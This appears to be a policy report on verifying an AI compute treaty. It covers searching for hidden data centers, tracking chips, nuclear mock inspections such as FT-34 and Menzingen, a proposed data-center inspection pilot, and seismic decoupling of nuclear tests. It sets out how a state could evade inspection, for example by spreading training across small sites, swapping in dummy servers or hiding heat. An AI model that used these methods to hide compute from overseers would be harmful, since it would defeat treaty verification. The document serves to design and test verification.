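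False alarms also make a search from scratch harder. If a country has 100,000 buildings with substantial cooling equipment and a program wrongly flags 1 percent of them, inspectors have to rule out 1,000 buildings.

Thermal cameras can show whether a building is giving off heat at night. The British company SatVu offers thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and has demonstrated them on a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, according to DataCentreNews UK. Such images could reveal that a supposedly empty warehouse is using a lot of power. They wouldn't distinguish AI chips from other heat sources, such as cryptocurrency miners or bakery ovens, and an operator could hide the heat by releasing it into a river or through a neighboring factory's chimneys.

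*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At a depth of 35 meters in an ordinary coastal current, the sea would absorb enough of the heat that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the cluster, which generally means inside the other country's territorial waters.

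Building an underwater data center would be much harder to hide. It would need pressure-resistant hulls from a few known shipyards, power cables laid by some of the world's roughly 60 cable ships, and constant repairs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

### Electricity records

A data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. An inspector with a utility's records could therefore look for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. Some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads and would also be on the list, but a verifier could probably still check them all. If the threshold were 0.1 MW, the list would include millions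 of ordinary commercial customers.

The records would come from the prover's utilities, though, and a government that hides a data center can also order a utility to hide the data center's bill. Independent meters at substations would help if the prover allowed them. A cheat could avoid the grid by generating power on site, but generators need fuel deliveries and have exhaust stacks. In Memphis, aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, which had been offered permits for 15. A 12 MW site would need far fewer turbines, and a factory with its own power plant would hide them well.

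### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. This looks attractive because only a few companies make the key parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore start the kind of register that Shavit proposed. A complete register would reveal even a hundred missing chips, which are too few for a satellite search to find.

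The difficulty is accounting for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the rest are traceable, but that about a million might remain unexplained. The forbidden run needs 4,000 B200s, so the register would have to be accurate to within a small fraction of a percent. Current estimates are much less accurate than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had inflated its total by the equivalent of a million H100s, or about 5 percent, according to its *Changelog*.

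Smuggling is more direct evidence of how well anyone tracks chips now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 of them. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates would be enough for about 130 clusters like the one in the middle row.

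A treaty would make smuggled chips somewhat easier to account for. They are probably running in commercial data centers, and China could declare them without admitting who imported them. American inspectors would also have access to buildings that are now closed to export-control officials. But if China declared 600,000 smuggled chips, the United States would have no reliable total to compare that with, and another 10,000 could be missing unnoticed. China would have the same problem checking a much larger number of American chips.

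Trade records can reveal large flows of smuggled chips but could miss the purchases for a single site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The servers and network equipment for the 12 MW site would cost about $220 million at Epoch AI's prices, or 7 percent of that mismatch, and a careful buyer could spread the purchases over several countries.

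Even an on-site inspection may not confirm that the chips are there. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026, American prosecutors announced charges in a scheme that allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors who only count servers could miss such a swap. To catch it, they would have to open some of the servers, or switch them on and request signatures from the chips, which a timing check could then tie to a rough location.

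### Chips that China makes itself

A state with its own chip factories could set some chips aside before anyone registers them. A hidden cluster doesn't have to match Nvidia's output, and the data center in Inner Mongolia already has about eight times as much computing power as the 12 MW site. The usual objection is that China can't make many chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, but that comparison is more relevant to who leads in AI than to whether China could build a hidden cluster.

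Chinese chips may also be good enough for large training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible.

The verifier would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. They could count memory as well as processors, since Epoch AI finds that a shortage of fast memory currently mainly limits Huawei's production. If a factory received memory for 100,000 chips and registered 95,000, it would have to explain the difference. These counts would not cover chips made before the inspectors arrived.

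### Money, staff and informants

Banks look for suspicious patterns in payments to detect money laundering. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests a similar way to detect undeclared data centers, by watching for new shell companies, server orders split among several buyers, requests for grid connections and job advertisements. These traces could expose a private company building a $320 million site. I expect them to be much less useful for detecting a government's project, because a government can pay from a secret budget, skip the permits and assign engineers it already employs.

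People are harder to conceal because the site needs them for as long as it runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the hidden cluster would have about two a day. Some only require restarting a program, but others require technicians to replace chips or to clean or reseat cables.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's permission. For them and for whistleblower programs, the number of people who know about a site matters more than how much power it uses. If 100 people know and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If a tightly controlled military program lowers each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one reveals it falls to about 10 percent. Nobody knows each person's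 actual chance in such a program, and those chances would not be independent, since the same recruiters would have vetted everyone.

### Splitting the run among small sites

The cheat could also spread the chips across ten smaller sites instead of using one 12 MW site. Each would hold 400 chips and draw about 1.2 MW, which is in the range where Clymer's program found nothing.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets sites train a model together without very fast cables between them, because each site trains its own copy for many steps before they combine their results. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a newer version that compresses each adjustment to four bits and sends it while training continues. In tests on models with 35 million to 4 billion weights, it worked about as well as ordinary training.

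Suppose a large model has 100 billion weights. At four bits per weight, one exchange is 50 gigabytes. If the sites exchanged results once an hour, each would need to send about 110 megabits per second. An ordinary office connection can handle that, so an inspector looking for unusual cables would find none.

Assuming the common rule of 20 tokens of text per weight, the 4-billion-weight test took about 2 × 10^21 operations, 50,000 times fewer than the treaty threshold of 10^26. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* calls training across several buildings and campuses a growing focus for the industry and gives Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as examples. Those sites are enormous and close together. Neither case shows that ten small, scattered sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations, but it would be unwise to base a treaty on the assumption that they couldn't.

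Splitting the run across more sites creates more places where something can go wrong. If the verifier has a 50 percent chance of finding one large site, ten small ones are safer for the cheat only if the chance of finding each is below 6.7 percent (since 0.933^10 is about 0.5). Small sites may well be that hard to spot from above, but ten sites also need ten sets of technicians, and one technician who talks could lead inspectors to all the other sites.

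### What hiding costs the cheat

Money won't deter a government. $320 million is little for a major power, and even a much more expensive underground site would be affordable.

A better argument is that a hidden project would take a long time. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from planning a data center to starting it up. Adding 9.5 months of training brings the total to about 2.3 to 3.3 years, assuming the run works the first time. Developers normally do many smaller experiments before a large run, and those would need hidden chips as well. The verifier would have all that time to notice signs of the project. A state that filled an old factory with chips before signing the treaty would skip most of the wait, so the months before an agreement takes effect may be the most dangerous.

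The cheat also has to get past every kind of search at once. Suppose satellites would find the site with a probability of 30 percent, and chip records and informants with 40 percent each. If these chances are independent, at least one search succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.75.

That may be enough to deter a state that fears exposure. But the three figures are invented, and if a state had hidden a stock of chips before the treaty, chip records would contribute almost nothing and the total would fall to 58 percent.

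### A game of hide-and-seek

Two governments could replace some of these guesses with measurements. A hiding team would choose 60 real computing sites whose locations are not public, 20 each of around 1, 10 and 50 MW. It would disguise half of them, for example by running them on their own generators or sending their heat through a neighboring factory. It would also pick a few hundred decoys, such as cold stores and cryptocurrency mines.

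The seeking team would get a map of the region, satellite images and a limited number of visits. In a later round, it would also get electricity and customs records, some of them falsified by the hiders. The organizers would publish how many sites of each size the seekers found, how many buildings they wrongly flagged and how long the search took. With only 20 sites of each size, a team that found them all could be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate was at least 86 percent.

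Another round would test the chip count. A manufacturer would hand over the serial numbers of 100,000 chips, and the hiders would replace 400 of them with dummies. The seekers would have to work out how many were missing without opening every server. Then the two countries would swap roles, because a method that works in Texas, with its public permits and local newspapers, may not work in Inner Mongolia.

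Informants would be the hardest part to simulate. The organizers could promise a large reward to any employee who revealed a site, but nobody in the game would face a risk of prison for doing so.

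## Mock inspections, from nuclear sites to data centers

If satellite images or informants point to a suspicious building, inspectors eventually have to go inside. They would also visit declared data centers to count chips and check that no cable bypasses the network taps. The host will want to limit what they see, and they will have to operate equipment that worked in the laboratory while tired and in an unfamiliar building.

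A mock inspection rehearses an on-site inspection under the rules of an invented treaty, with one team as the host and another as the inspectors. It can reveal problems that a laboratory test of a plutonium detector would miss, such as guards who don't know whom to escort or a host who won't let the detector into the room. Arms controllers have held rehearsals at nuclear sites since at least 1967, and the most useful findings came from things that went wrong.

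### Fake bombs at American weapons plants

In the 1960s the United States offered to destroy some of its nuclear weapons and put the uranium to peaceful use if the Soviet Union did the same. It needed to know how much Soviet inspectors would learn about the weapons by watching. From June to October 1967 the government ran Field Test 34 (FT-34) at four plants that handled retired weapons. American military officers played the inspectors and had to tell 40 real weapons from 32 fakes.

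The size of the inspection teams made little difference, but access made a lot. These are the average results from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969):

| What inspectors could use | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside of the weapon | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Also a look through access doors and a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
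| Also neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 112 |

The inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubting it. This rule raised their scores on real weapons and lowered them on fakes. The organizers had designed most of the fakes to pass at low levels of access, and one, made from a training version of the Hawk missile, to pass at every level. Even so, inspectors with X-ray images missed 38 percent of the fakes, and no team got all 18 weapons in a batch right. In a later paper exercise, specialists from weapons laboratories made no mistakes when they had complete information about how each weapon was disassembled. The agency concluded that inspectors would need complete access to be reasonably certain, but that access would have revealed the weapons' designs.

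The last column of the table counts some secrets more than once. Without the repeats, inspectors saw 33 secrets at the lowest level and 60 at the highest. Some of the leaks would have been hard to foresee. By measuring an antenna on the outside of one weapon, an inspector could work out the frequency of the radar that triggered it. One team picked up a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that staff had supposedly cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information.

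Inspectors also analyzed uranium and plutonium from the weapons in laboratories that the host controlled. Laboratory staff secretly swapped samples or adjusted the instruments in 187 of 504 operations, and the inspectors caught them seven times, or about 4 percent of the time. At that rate, a host that had to tamper with 50 samples would have an 85 percent chance of getting caught at least once, assuming each chance of detection was independent. But most of the seven detections resulted from faulty equipment or staff mistakes, and the hosts got better at cheating as the test went on. The last team, three experienced laboratory scientists, detected no tampering. A state that practiced the same methods in private could expect to improve too.

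The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory where they analyze samples. It also recommended a purpose-built site, thorough cleaning, covers over revealing parts of the weapons, and blending uranium to hide its original composition. It advised the United States to hold another full rehearsal with the actual weapons and buildings before letting any foreigners in, because FT-34 had shown that planners couldn't anticipate every problem.

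### Managed access in Norway

British and Norwegian experts began working together in 2007 on how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country was dismantling some. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help such a country acquire weapons knowledge, so they held their exercises in Norway and swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed "Torland" and Britain played the non-nuclear "Luvania", with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium.

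In a June 2009 exercise, inspectors from the fictional country of Luvania spent several days following one bomb through a mock dismantling plant. They worked under managed access, a set of rules that lets visitors confirm agreed facts without seeing secrets (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, simulated a change of clothes and passed through a metal detector. Their hosts, from fictional Torland, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes before they left. Covers hid sensitive objects, escorts kept the inspectors in marked areas, and Torland's staff took all the measurements while the inspectors watched.

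The rules ran into practical problems. Torland had too few escorts, so the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their hosts, and some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. The inspectors sealed doors and containers with stickers containing randomly scattered glitter, which is hard to copy, but some of the seals peeled off painted walls. Vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors also couldn't seal the covers over tools because workers needed the tools, and a cover could have hidden stolen material. A host also had to consider what several individually harmless answers might reveal together.

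Both teams reported high confidence that they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the equipment, the procedures and the host's security. They had also become friendlier as the week went on. Confidence under those conditions is weak evidence of how well the system would work against a host that cheats. The participants noticed several moments when the host could have diverted material, but they doubted that a real host would risk acting on an opportunity it couldn't plan for. FT-34, which included planted fakes, provides much better evidence of how often inspectors can be fooled.

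Afterwards, Norway and the United Kingdom made confidence a separate research subject, alongside access rules and measuring equipment, according to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

American and British teams had more trouble in 2010 and 2011, although their countries are close allies. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides played fictional states that negotiated which equipment to use and then carried out a visit. The British hosts expected an equal say in testing the equipment for tampering, because a botched test could make an honest host look guilty. The American inspectors didn't expect to have to explain their decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors found the hosts' questions controlling,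 and the hosts took the rebuffs as a sign that the inspectors weren't sincere about cooperating. If allies can quarrel over this, American and Chinese engineers certainly could, so a pilot for AI should settle in writing who may open each device, who may watch and what happens if the two sides disagree.

### How to measure a secret object

An inspector who can't look inside a container needs an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows only a yes or a no. Britain and Norway designed one together and made it from ordinary electronic parts in separate modules. It recorded gamma rays from the container, compared their energies with those of the declared material, switched on a green or red light, and deleted the measurements. Inspectors could ask for a module to be replaced and take the original away to check it for tampering.

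The light was correct all four times the inspectors used it. But it could only confirm that some of the declared material was there, and finding plutonium doesn't prove that an object is a warhead.

A stricter method, template matching, compares an object's whole radiation pattern with that of a trusted example. Two American systems use it. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, records gamma rays in fine detail with a germanium detector. Its computer has no permanent memory, so the measurements disappear when the power goes off. TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories, records less detail with a simpler detector and stores the template in protected form for later comparisons.

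Both systems measure the secret and then hide it. Physicists at Princeton have proposed a zero-knowledge comparison that avoids recording the secret. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a number of counts. If a genuine warhead adds 300 counts at one spot and the host has loaded 700, every identical warhead will bring the total to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the 300. A different object will usually give a different total. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which on the one under test, so the host can't safely load a false number to make up for a fake. Researchers at MIT have tested another approach, which uses a neutron beam to compare warheads, and checked that inspectors couldn't work backward to the design, according to I-Connect007.

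Every kind of template depends on the first warhead being genuine. The British and Norwegian teams called this the "initialisation problem" and left it unsolved. Kimpson's power recordings have the same problem, but it would be easier to solve for AI chips because the verifier can buy many kinds on the open market and take them apart to see what a genuine chip looks like.

### Exercises with more countries

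In 2017 the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program*, 2017). They simulated an inspection by a multinational body. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen et al., 2019) counts that body as a success and concludes that countries with and without nuclear weapons can both contribute. However, the exercise tested the body only in a simulation among four friendly countries.

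France and Germany organized the two NuDiVe exercises, in September 2019 and April 2022. According to Hiroshima for Peace, they tested whether inspectors could rule out the theft of nuclear material when the host dismantles a warhead out of their sight. The Global Partnership, a group of countries that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, notes that a separate team of evaluators reported on the strengths and weaknesses of the 2019 exercise.

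In 2022, the organizers applied those recommendations and tried more advanced equipment. The University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) describes a plan for seven inspectors to spend five days at a German research center with a mock warhead containing barium and californium instead of plutonium. The use of separate evaluators is worth copying, because the British and Norwegian teams mostly graded themselves.

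The exercise most like a data-center visit took place on 8 March 2023 at a former air defense base near Menzingen, Switzerland. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) organized it with the Swiss army and others. The inspectors had to confirm that nuclear weapons were absent, much as a verifier might want to confirm that a building contains no undeclared chips. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) gives a detailed account.

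The host had supplied a map of the base that marked which buildings could hold weapons. Six inspectors walked around the base to check the map and found several structures that weren't on it. One was a bunker that looked identical to those marked as possible weapons stores. The escorts said it was part of the launch control system and, following the script, refused to open it. The inspectors photographed the door with an instant camera and recorded a formal challenge.

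They then inspected two bunkers and chose containers for radiation checks. One empty container set off a false alarm. The detector counted 45 neutrons, above the anomaly threshold of 28, apparently because neutrons were leaking from the next bunker, where the organizers had put a radioactive source for another test. After they removed it, the detector counted about 1.5. The inspectors had measured the background radiation outside rather than in the bunker, so they couldn't recognize the mistake during the visit. A gamma-ray check of another empty container nearly caused a second false alarm. The inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of weapons, even though the container was empty.

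Simple methods worked surprisingly well. One inspector partly lifted a box and could tell it weighed less than 100 kg, which strongly suggested it held no weapon. Tapping on it suggested it was hollow. A radar satellite had also picked up what may have been a vehicle on the base the evening before, when nothing was supposed to move.

Podvig draws two lessons that apply directly to data centers. Inspectors should have the right to enter every building on a site, with sensitive equipment covered, instead of relying on the host's labels. They also need a reliable baseline before they can call anything abnormal.

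### Whether any exercise changed a treaty

None of these exercises led two governments to accept warhead inspections. Podvig notes that no past arms control agreement has covered the warheads themselves, so the exercises had no warhead provisions to influence. Most of the influence went from treaties to the exercises, since the Menzingen team took its procedures from New START, a US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and from a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

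FT-34 may have made an agreement less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, the tests led American officials to conclude that verifying dismantlement without revealing secrets was difficult and possibly impossible. A realistic mock inspection can show that a proposal won't work, which a government would want to know before signing.

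Politics seems to have affected treaty verification more than technical readiness has. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) compares three US-Russian treaties. The 1991 treaty had detailed verification rules. The 2002 treaty had none, although both countries already knew how to inspect, and New START brought strict rules back in 2010. In 2020, when the two countries briefly discussed freezing all their warheads, Russia called the proposed American checks unacceptable. European experts surveyed for RUSI's *Beyond the Disarmament Impasse* also saw political obstacles as more pressing than technical ones, and many didn't understand how the four-nation partnership behind LETTERPRESS served British policy.

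The exercises were also poorly suited to changing a rival's mind, because none of them put two adversaries on opposite sides. Americans played every part in FT-34, and the later exercises brought together allies and other friendly countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did measure nuclear explosions together, but not as part of these exercises.

### What exists for data centers

Work on AI is at an earlier stage. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people from companies, universities and nonprofits discussed what to build first. They mostly agreed on devices that operators could add to existing data centers, plus a secure cluster for checking the declared work. Some of the engineers planned small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts, which would test equipment, as Amodo's pilot rack and Lucid's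 testbed do. A mock inspection would also need inspectors to visit a data center run by someone else and request access, which the operator would sometimes refuse.

Mock data center inspections would eventually need a Chinese team. Cankaya calls the community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China "essentially nonexistent", so the first pilots will probably again involve only friendly countries.

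A nuclear project may produce methods that AI inspectors could borrow. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026) and the Berlin studio ART+COM are developing virtual inspections, in which visitors examine a site remotely. They plan a demonstration with international participants in 2028. They are acting partly because New START expired in February 2026, and the United States and Russia could gradually lose the habit of hosting inspectors. Virtual visits would be cheaper and less intrusive than in-person visits, but the team intends them as a complement, not a replacement. At a data center, a remote visitor would have to trust the host's cameras and couldn't pick up a server to check whether it was empty.

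### One pilot visit, step by step

Suppose the host declares a data center with 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, divided into 50 pods of 400 chips, each with taps on its outgoing cables. The inspectors want to know whether the declaration is true and whether the taps work as intended. The numbers are invented, except those taken from earlier examples.

**The declaration.** The host hands over a list of servers, chips and serial numbers, a floor plan, and a diagram of every cable that leaves a pod. Nuclear plants already give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) itemized lists of their material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a similar "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centers but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no central authority exists to demand one. That is less of an obstacle when two states inspect each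 other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that arrangement in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements.

*Article X* of a draft AI treaty would give a host 24 hours to open a suspected site, during which officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. This nuclear practice carries over to AI hardware, because a host could hardly remove a thousand servers in a day without anyone noticing. But the host could stop a forbidden training run within minutes and delete the files long before the inspectors arrived.

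The Norwegian rules for entry would work at a data center with few changes. Inspectors leave their electronics outside, and the host covers screens and customers' names. The host assigns one escort to each inspector and uses separate staff for technical help. A lawyer or security officer should keep a list of everything the inspectors have learned, because the number of chips, the power supply and the network layout together could reveal what the site is for.

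Inspectors walk through every room and count the servers. They should include rooms marked as storage or offices, since the labels at Menzingen proved unreliable.

**Serial numbers.** Counting servers won't expose dummies, so the inspectors pick 150 servers at random and request signatures from their chips. Staff then switch the servers off and open them so the inspectors can read the serial numbers. If the host has replaced 50 of the 2,500 servers with dummies, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At ten minutes per server, three teams could finish in a little over eight hours.

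A cheat who needed 8,000 chips could take 400 from each of 20 sites like this one. Inspectors who checked only eight servers at each site would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. Random sampling, which is used in nuclear inspections, also works well in data centers, and chips make it easier because each one has a built-in identifier. The keys behind those identifiers could have been copied, so the inspectors should also look inside the servers.

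Nuclear practice offers less help with cables, since one thin fiber could defeat the whole system. Checking a random 5 percent of cables would miss a single hidden one 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would do better to choose a few pods and trace every cable that crosses their boundaries. A forbidden run would need 20 of the 50 pods, and each of those would need a hidden link to the others. If inspectors choose five pods at random and miss no cables in them, they have a 93 percent chance of finding a hidden link. They should also look under the floor and behind covered equipment.

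The inspectors seal the taps, the cable ducts and any unused network ports, and photograph each seal. A warhead in storage can stay sealed for years, but servers break down. At the rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, a site with 20,000 chips would have nine or ten interruptions a day, and some of the repairs would break seals. If every server were sealed, a broken seal would soon be weak evidence of tampering. The pilot should put seals only where staff rarely need to work, test them for several weeks on the surfaces where they will be used, and have a camera record every repair that breaks one.

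In each mock inspection, a separate team draws lots to decide whether to replace 50 servers, connect 20 pods with hidden fibers, falsify the inventory or do nothing, and doesn't tell the inspectors the result. As in FT-34, the inspectors must give a reason for each accusation. Visits without a planted violation are just as important, because they show how often inspectors report an innocent cable or a typing error as cheating. To establish a success rate, the organizers would need dozens of visits, with different inspectors and with hosts who learn from earlier attempts.

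The Menzingen report format would carry over to data centers almost unchanged. The two team leaders sign a record of what the inspectors saw, measured and asked for, including every refusal, and attach the photographs. The record doesn't say whether the host complied with the treaty. Each government decides that later, using its own intelligence, and a joint commission handles disputes. Deciding later leaves time to find out, for example, that something in a neighboring bunker set off an alarm.

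The greatest difference from a nuclear inspection is how quickly a data center can change afterward. Rebuilding a dismantled warhead requires a weapons plant, but an operator can replace the software on 20,000 chips the same evening. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out that AI changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. They suggest continuous monitoring as the main check, with visits to investigate anomalies. They also expect trouble finding staff, since experienced AI engineers can earn several times as much as nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors.

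Inspectors can still confirm during a visit that the chips are present, the taps cover every cable and the seals are intact. The continuous checks depend on all three. To test how well visits and continuous checks work together, the red team should try again to cheat after the inspectors leave. It could load an undeclared training program the next day and reconnect one pod during a repair a week later. The taps and cameras would have to detect these changes before the inspectors returned, on a date the host didn't know.

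## Seismic detection and the dispute over hidden nuclear tests

Governments that distrust each other have argued about secret nuclear tests since 1958, while the evidence has improved greatly. Their dispute is therefore a way to check whether better evidence settles arguments about verification.

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, much as an earthquake does. A verifier with seismometers, which record ground movement, has to detect the waves, locate their source and decide what caused them. An explosion's size, or yield, is usually given in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.

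### The 1958 experts' conference

In July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed fairly quickly on how to monitor tests in the air and the oceans. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that they had data from only one nuclear explosion deep underground, a 1.7-kiloton American test called RAINIER. Even those data were in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that no instrument more than 400 km away detected RAINIER, then raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested.

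The experts accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Western scientists pointed out that a host country could reverse a station's reading by switching a few wires, so they didn't want to depend on stations that the Soviet Union ran.

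The number of stations depended on how small a test the network had to catch. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of one kiloton and up would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land stations, which would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons and up. Inspectors would have to visit the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. For each visit they might have to search 100 to 200 square kilometers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

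The agreement on the science lasted about four months. In January 1959, American negotiators said that new tests in Nevada had shown the network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the network's capability and the strength of the signal from a given explosion, all of which made a test ban look harder to verify than it was.

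### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Early in 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation found a way to make underground nuclear tests harder to detect, known as decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, engineers pack rock or soil tightly around the bomb. The blast melts and crushes the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb instead hangs in a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls. If the cavity is big enough, the rock gives slightly and springs back without permanent damage. Most of the energy then goes into raising the gas pressure, and much less becomes seismic waves.

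Latter's rule for how much pressure the walls can take is

pressure on the cavity wall ≤ 0.5 × rock density × gravity × depth.

The right-hand side is half the pressure from the weight of the rock above, or roughly 100 times atmospheric pressure in salt at a depth of 1 km. Doubling the yield roughly doubles the pressure inside a given cavity, so the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield. A one-kiloton test at that depth needs a sphere about 50 m across. Making the cavity bigger than that doesn't weaken the signal further.

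Latter calculated that decoupling could weaken a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A White House panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of about ten was more likely, but *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* still called decoupling the most promising way to conceal a test.

Later that year, Latter and Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, presented the theory to Soviet scientists in Geneva. The Soviet side had already asked angrily why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money to find ways around it. After several meetings, the Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was sound but said nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

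### Cowboy, Salmon and Sterling

The first experiments, called Cowboy, used ordinary explosives. By March 1960, engineers had set off eight charges in two spherical cavities in a salt dome and nine tightly packed charges for comparison, as *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* describes. The largest charge weighed about a ton.

RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* reported that the principle was correct and that a factor of 300 was still the best estimate. It concluded that a 20-kiloton test in a cavity no bigger than some that already existed could probably escape detection by the Geneva network. But Richards and Zavales say that Cowboy indicated a factor below 300.

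The figures differ partly because they compare different things. RAND compared an explosion in a salt cavity with a packed explosion in tuff, the soft volcanic rock at the Nevada site. American scientists believed at the time that a packed explosion in salt gave a signal about 2.5 times weaker than one in tuff. On that assumption, the cavity itself accounted for a factor of only about 120. The assumption proved wrong in December 1961, when a three-kiloton nuclear test in New Mexico salt, called GNOME, gave stronger signals than an earlier five-kiloton test in tuff.

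GNOME was a mixed result for supporters of a ban, though. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it, but their readings gave a depth of about 130 km, when the actual depth was 350 m. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, any event measured at that depth would have counted as an earthquake, and inspectors could not have visited the site.

The United States was the first to try decoupling with a nuclear bomb. In 1964 it exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb called Salmon in a Mississippi salt dome, leaving a cavity about 33 m across. In 1966 it set off a 0.38-kiloton bomb, Sterling, inside that cavity. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a measured factor of 72, give or take 8, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). A computer calculation shortly before the test had predicted a factor of about 125.

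With a factor of 70, the apparent yield of a one-kiloton test is

1,000 tons / 70 = about 14 tons.

The National Research Council rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn from the Sterling test, that a country could disguise a 70-kiloton explosion as a one-kiloton explosion. The Council says that nobody could fully decouple so large an explosion, and that today's monitoring network would detect one kiloton anyway.

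The best evidence on larger tests comes from Azgir in Kazakhstan. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons there, in a cavity 74 m across that a much bigger explosion had created five years earlier. The cavity was too small for full decoupling, and the measured decoupling factor was only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test. Computer models that fitted the Sterling result greatly overestimated the factor for Azgir, a test more than 20 times as large, at 50 to 65.

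### What an evader would have to manage

Building the cavity is hard even when it doesn't have to be hidden. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a 100-ton decoupling test and expected construction to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building.

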